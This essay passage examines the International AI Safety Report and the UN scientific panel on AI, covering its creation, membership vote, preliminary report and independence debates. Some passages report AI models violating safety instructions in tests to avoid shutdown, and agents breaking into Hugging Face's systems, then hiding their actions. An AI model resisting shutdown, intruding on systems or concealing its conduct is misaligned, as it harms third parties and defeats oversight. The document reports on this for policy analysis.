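Von der Leyen had wanted an assessment of AI's risks and "its benefits for humanity". Bengio and his colleagues acknowledge the benefits in every edition of the report but do not try to assess them. A health minister deciding whether to buy an AI system would learn much more from it about what might go wrong than about how patients might benefit.

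Companies have had a smaller role than she proposed. Bengio excluded private-sector representatives from the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest, though Japan's nominee to the advisory panel worked for Sony. From 2025 companies could review drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft did so that year, and OpenAI joined them for the second edition. The writers had the final say, but the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) states that they used reviewers' feedback where needed. Its claim that industry and governments had no influence over the content is therefore too strong.

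Governments also have less control over the report than over the IPCC's summaries. They nominate advisers, who help shape the report and comment on drafts, but they do not approve the text. This is why the second edition could appear without the United States. But a minister who dislikes a finding can point to each edition's disclaimer that the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

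The report takes much less time to produce than an IPCC assessment, but the 2025 edition was still partly out of date when it appeared. The writers finished on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI released early test results for a new model, o3. The model did far better than earlier ones on some of the hardest programming and reasoning tests, including one that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear these results in mind, but he had to rely on what OpenAI had chosen to share. By October 2025 he had concluded that a yearly report could not keep up, which was the reason for the updates.

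The report also has no permanent host. In 2025 Britain agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international host. A year later they had not found one, and the British government's AI Security Institute was still running the secretariat with Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio works.

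## The United Nations panel and the EU's part in it

The UN had begun to consider a scientific body for AI before von der Leyen proposed hers. In July 2023 António Guterres told the Security Council that he was setting up an advisory body on how to govern AI. He also welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IPCC as one possible model. The advisory body published an interim report that December and a final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The body's proposals included an international panel to provide impartial scientific knowledge about AI, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The UN traces the present panel to the final report.

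### From the Global Digital Compact to resolution 79/325

Governments accepted the recommendation at a UN summit in New York on 22 and 23 September 2024 by agreeing the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital policy. They promised to create a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others would discuss policy, but left the terms of both for later. In November the General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiations, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators*, by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

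The two ambassadors consulted governments in January and February 2025, then circulated a paper listing the points on which they had found broad agreement. The United Nations (2025) published the covering letter. Their first full draft followed on 19 March. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a two-tier panel. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20 to choose research topics and oversee everything the panel published. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40 to contribute to that work.

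The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which had helped produce the plan for two separate bodies, suggested giving governments a more formal role through a council of 40 member states. The council would sit alongside the experts, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy. Governments chose neither plan, and the final text provides for a single group of 40 individuals.

The General Assembly adopted that text, resolution 79/325, on 26 August 2025 without a vote. The United States forced a vote the same morning on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, but let the AI resolution pass.

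### What the EU wanted

After the adoption, Denmark's representative, speaking for the EU, said its priorities in the talks had been the panel's scientific independence and a dialogue open to more than governments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, cared more about getting help to build its members' AI capacity and having a real say in how AI is governed. The resolution gives both sides something they wanted, since the experts control the science and the Dialogue's agenda includes gaps in capacity.

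Ten of the panel's 40 members come from nine EU states. Spain hosted its first in-person meeting, in Madrid in April 2026. The panel lists three governments as donors (Germany, Spain and Japan) but does not list the Commission.

The Commission does not appear to have presented the panel as von der Leyen's idea. In September 2025 Latvia's foreign minister, speaking for the EU, said that by welcoming the panel and the Dialogue "we are delivering on our promise" to promote scientific understanding (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2025). The promise was presumably the Global Digital Compact. Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, gave the EU's speech at the first Dialogue in July 2026 and praised the panel at some length without mentioning her proposal.

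### Members and the vote on them

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), panel members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call, gives "due consideration" to government nominees, and recommends a list for the Assembly to appoint. The list must balance regions and genders, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. The first call drew more than 2,600 applications (Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*).

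Employees of AI companies may serve on the panel. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not disqualify anyone for having such an interest, and it does not require the disclosures to be public.

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the 40 people on Guterres's list by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay and the United States, which had asked for the vote, opposed the appointments, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to Newsday, Russia, China, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

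The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that the American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technology. The panel cannot regulate, so the second complaint makes sense only as a worry about what its reports might lead to. Two Americans sit on the panel despite their government's vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee because he had close links with Russian institutions and helped run a state-owned bank.

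The members elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs, following the resolution's requirement that one come from a developed country and one from a developing country. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Ressa, a journalist, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The panel must publish one summary report a year and present it at the Dialogue, and it can issue shorter "thematic briefs" when it considers them necessary. Like the IPCC, it is meant to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

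### Where it departs from the IPCC

The largest difference from the IPCC is that governments do not approve the text. They can nominate candidates, vote on the list and question the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the resolution gives them no part in the drafting. The panel describes its findings as "not subject to UN review or approval".

The Carnegie and Oxford plan would have given the UN the slower process that involved governments. The UN has instead set up something much more like the plan's faster, independent body. Its reports can therefore come out quickly and include unwelcome findings, but no government has agreed to any of their text. The preliminary report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the UN or of any government.

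Governments also have less control over the AI panel's procedure than over the IPCC's, where a plenary of all the member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how reports are prepared. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and "adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency". Britain's representative responded in February 2026 by urging the panel's members to agree among themselves how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the result.

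Governments still have a strong influence over the panel, because the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. Members who want the panel to continue may take this into account when they write their first full report.

### The preliminary report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members were appointed. They had held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Ressa told reporters that they had written the report in about a month and a half, with figures up to May (United Nations).

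The report covers seven domains:

- AI science and its likely direction
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- governance and reliability

Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In one study, the length of the software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Yet there is no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and some models have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. The panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

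Another theme is how few countries and companies control the technology. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. AI works poorly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

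Unlike the International AI Safety Report, the panel also assesses benefits. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved thousands from blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school pupils in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48%, but pupils who had relied on it did poorly in a later test. A tutoring system that gave hints improved practice performance by 127% and largely avoided the harm to later test results.

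The panel sets out disagreements about AI's economic effects rather than averaging them into a single forecast, which is more useful to a finance ministry. Cautious economists expect AI to add less than 1% over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while real wages fall sharply. The panel explains that experts in a large forecasting exercise disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less about whether AI would advance.

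The speed of the work led to some small discrepancies between the executive summary and the body of the report. According to the summary, automated chemistry laboratories have made materials discovery more than ten times faster. In the body, that figure applies only to data throughput, which need not speed up discovery by the same amount. The summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, whereas the later chapter gives roughly 60%, for the United States alone, compared with 1940. Many officials will read only the summary, and IPCC delegates would probably have caught these errors in a line-by-line reading.

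Reporters asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the work and make it harder to provide scientific evidence. However, the report states that companies need legal incentives to build safer systems, and it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. Both suggestions may be right, but they go somewhat beyond describing the evidence.

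### The Geneva Dialogue and the first brief

Five days after publication, governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July. In the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Viola called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on governing AI. He said the panel's preliminary findings had "already made an important contribution", but did not cite any of them. The Dialogue could not turn the findings into commitments, because its formal outcome is a summary by its co-chairs. Governments will not consult on common priorities until the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, which will also receive the panel's next annual report.

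Viola argued that only "rigorous, peer-reviewed, independent, internationally validated evidence" gives policymakers a solid basis. Parts of the panel's report do not meet that standard, so not all of its findings can be treated as settled science. It cites many papers that had not been peer-reviewed and several documents by AI companies, including Anthropic's own accounts of its Mythos model's hacking abilities.

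On 21 September 2026 the panel published its first thematic brief. It covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises the brief's conclusions. Bengio explained that researchers had long named three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In this case all three had been present together outside a laboratory.

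The panel found that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control AI agents, especially as the agents became more capable and harder to monitor. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable.

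Even if the breach happened at the start of the summer, the brief came out less than four months after it. The panel saved some time by releasing an "advance unedited version", so that the brief would be ready for the week world leaders gathered in New York.

The choice of subject also suggests that the panel sets its own agenda. In June the EU suggested nine topics for briefs, including children, education, the environment and cybersecurity, and asked how the panel would respond to events between annual reports. In July the panel mentioned the environment, child safety and governance instruments in its plans. Loss of control was on neither list, but the panel took it up first in response to an event.

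The brief is similar to von der Leyen's proposal at Bletchley for following up serious incidents, where she also used aviation as a model. But air accident investigators can demand records, while the resolution gives the panel no such power over OpenAI or anyone else, so it can only assess what others disclose.

### Doubts about independence

Much of the criticism concerns the panel's independence. A week after the panel's preliminary report was published, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report leaves open how that independence is "understood, secured and demonstrated". Without independence, they wrote, the panel would be hard to tell apart from the many interest groups already active in AI governance.

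The EU had raised a more specific version of this concern in June. In the *EU Statement* (2026), an EU diplomat noted that many panel members had ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, and asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice. The EU also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal discussions.

The preliminary report gives a partial answer. Each member has promised not to accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on matters of substance. These rules protect members from orders, but they do much less about a researcher who owns shares in an employer and sincerely believes its products are safe. The report does not explain what happens when such a member works on a chapter about those products.

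The Council on Foreign Relations reports that governments were unwilling to entrust the panel's secretariat to the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. Yet that office coordinates the secretariat and supplies most of its organisers, while staff from other agencies serve mainly as rapporteurs. This does not seem to be what governments intended, though it need not affect the panel's findings.

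Another critic, the technology writer Eryk Salvaggio, argues that the report's definition of AI hides human responsibility. The panel defines AI systems as machine systems that, broadly speaking, "perceive, learn and act", which does leave out the people who build and deploy them. But the criticism would be unfair to the report as a whole. The panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms decide what data to train on, which safeguards to use and when to release a model. Bengio also told reporters that people develop the technology under rules and incentives that societies can change.

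### Measured against the 2023 proposal

The UN panel's scope is very close to what von der Leyen described, since the resolution asks it to assess AI's "opportunities, risks and impacts". The main exception is military AI, which the resolution excludes. Von der Leyen had stressed in her speech that AI could serve military as well as civilian purposes, so the panel cannot examine part of what worried her.

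The UN panel's membership is broader than von der Leyen might have achieved by starting from the Hiroshima Process. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, including China, India, Brazil and eight African states. She had also wanted technology companies to take part. Companies have no right to a seat, but their employees can serve as individuals.

Von der Leyen wanted her proposed panel to enable "a fast and globally coordinated response". The UN panel has been fast, but coordination depends on governments, and the United States, which has the most AI computing power within its borders, voted against appointing the panel's members.
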